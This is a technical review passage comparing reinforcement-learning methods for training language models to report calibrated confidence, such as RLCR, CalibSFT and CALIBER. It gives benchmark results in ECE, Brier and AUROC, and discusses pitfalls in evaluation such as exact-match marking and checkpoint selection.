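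DCPO did about as well as RLCR when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each. On mathematical benchmarks, DCPO had the lower ECE (0.122 against 0.145), a similar Brier score (0.147 against 0.144) and a lower AUROC (0.78 against 0.82). DCPO also applies the confidence reward only to the part of the output that states the confidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### The confidence a model starts with

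Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. Before training, the three open models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a probability below 50% in fewer than one in 20 responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE mainly by shifting the model's stated probabilities among a few common values.

They show why with a short calculation that treats each possible confidence value as an option the model picks with some probability. The training signal for a value is its probability multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the average reward. For example, an answer might have a 40% chance of being right, and the model might state either 95% or 40%. The signal to state 40% more often is about 16 times weaker if the model currently does so 1% of the time than if it does so 20% of the time. ConfTuner's loss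 averages over every value instead of sampling, but each value's gradient is still proportional to its current probability.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own outcome. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

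The table gives averages over eight mathematical benchmarks and eight general ones. Training used only mathematics.

| | Brier, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Brier, general | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.311 | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.503 | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.144 | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 0.128 | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.232 | 0.182 | 0.71 |
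| Rewarding Doubt | 0.155 | 0.169 | 0.81 | 0.251 | 0.240 | 0.70 |
| Rewarding Doubt after CalibSFT | 0.129 | 0.143 | 0.87 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.74 |

These results qualify the earlier finding that AUROC didn't rise during RLCR training. On the mathematical benchmarks, AUROC was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR. The evidence that reported probabilities stay clustered is stronger. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on one mathematical benchmark than on another, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

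RLCR had a lower Brier score than Rewarding Doubt on mathematics. Outside mathematics, Rewarding Doubt did better even though it was trained on log loss, and RLCR's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER, which Finlay and colleagues introduced in June 2026, trains a model to state its confidence before any reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first number is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. The target for the second is whether the answer it gave is right. The model receives a squared-loss reward for each number and another reward for correctness.

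The researchers argue that the two numbers should be scored against different kinds of target. If the target for the second number were the success rate over all attempts, the best report would be the same for a right and a wrong answer to the same question. For the first number, the success rate and a single outcome have the same average, so the best report under squared loss is the same with either, but the success rate is less noisy. Under absolute loss the choice would matter for the first number too, because scoring against a single outcome would favour reports of 0% or 100%.

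On held-out maths problems, CALIBER gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods had similar ECE (0.022 for CALIBER and 0.029 for RLCR), and RLCR did slightly better on Brier score and AUROC. Swapping the two targets slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE on these problems, to 0.024, but raised ECE for both models on all three question sets outside mathematics. The larger model's ECE on GPQA, for example, rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

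CoCA-lite, one of the comparison methods, states confidence only before reasoning. On the larger model, its ECE was 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.143, almost exactly what it would get by stating its overall accuracy, 82.8%, as its confidence on every question.

### Testing on the score used for training

A developer who trains on squared loss can also report it on new questions, because it remains a proper score after training. Its value on those questions shows how far the training generalised. The developer should report accuracy alongside it, as with any Brier score.

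The training score is a poor basis for choosing between rewards, because it may favour the model trained on it. In Damani and colleagues' comparison on HotpotQA, the model trained with squared loss had a Brier score of 0.21 and the one trained with log loss had 0.22. The study doesn't report log loss, on which the model trained with log loss might have scored better. Reporting both losses would show whether one model does better on both.

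A metric outside the reward can also detect errors that the reward barely penalises. For example, log loss can reveal errors near certainty in a model trained on squared loss. Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner both train on a proper score and report ECE and AUROC. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Rewarding Doubt's ECE worsened slightly from 0.282 to 0.293, while its AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

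Changing the metric can't reveal a failure that appears only on questions outside the test set. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model answered 12% of questions correctly, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it answered 91% correctly. At 91% accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.09 to ECE, so the CommonsenseQA error must be mostly underconfidence. By the same reasoning, the SimpleQA error must be mostly overconfidence. The model adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty, which a test set with middling accuracy would not have shown.

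A single easy dataset can also make the wrong model look better. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.09, compared with RLCR's 0.17. Damani and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, since a model that always states a confidence of 85% to 100% will look calibrated wherever it is right about 90% of the time. The correctness-only model's AUROC on the same dataset was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

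The rule for marking answers is part of the reward too. HotpotQA training used exact matching, so the model learned to estimate the chance that its wording would match the answer key. One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the key is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, which exact matching marks wrong. A test with the same rule would reward low confidence on such answers, although a user might regard "French" as right.

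Choosing which saved version of a model to publish also optimises for a score. Finlay and colleagues saved a version every 100 training steps and picked one per method by its ECE and AUROC on the same 1,000 maths problems they used for the main comparison, so the scores on those problems are probably somewhat too favourable for every method. The results on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA are more reliable because the researchers did not use those questions for training or selection.
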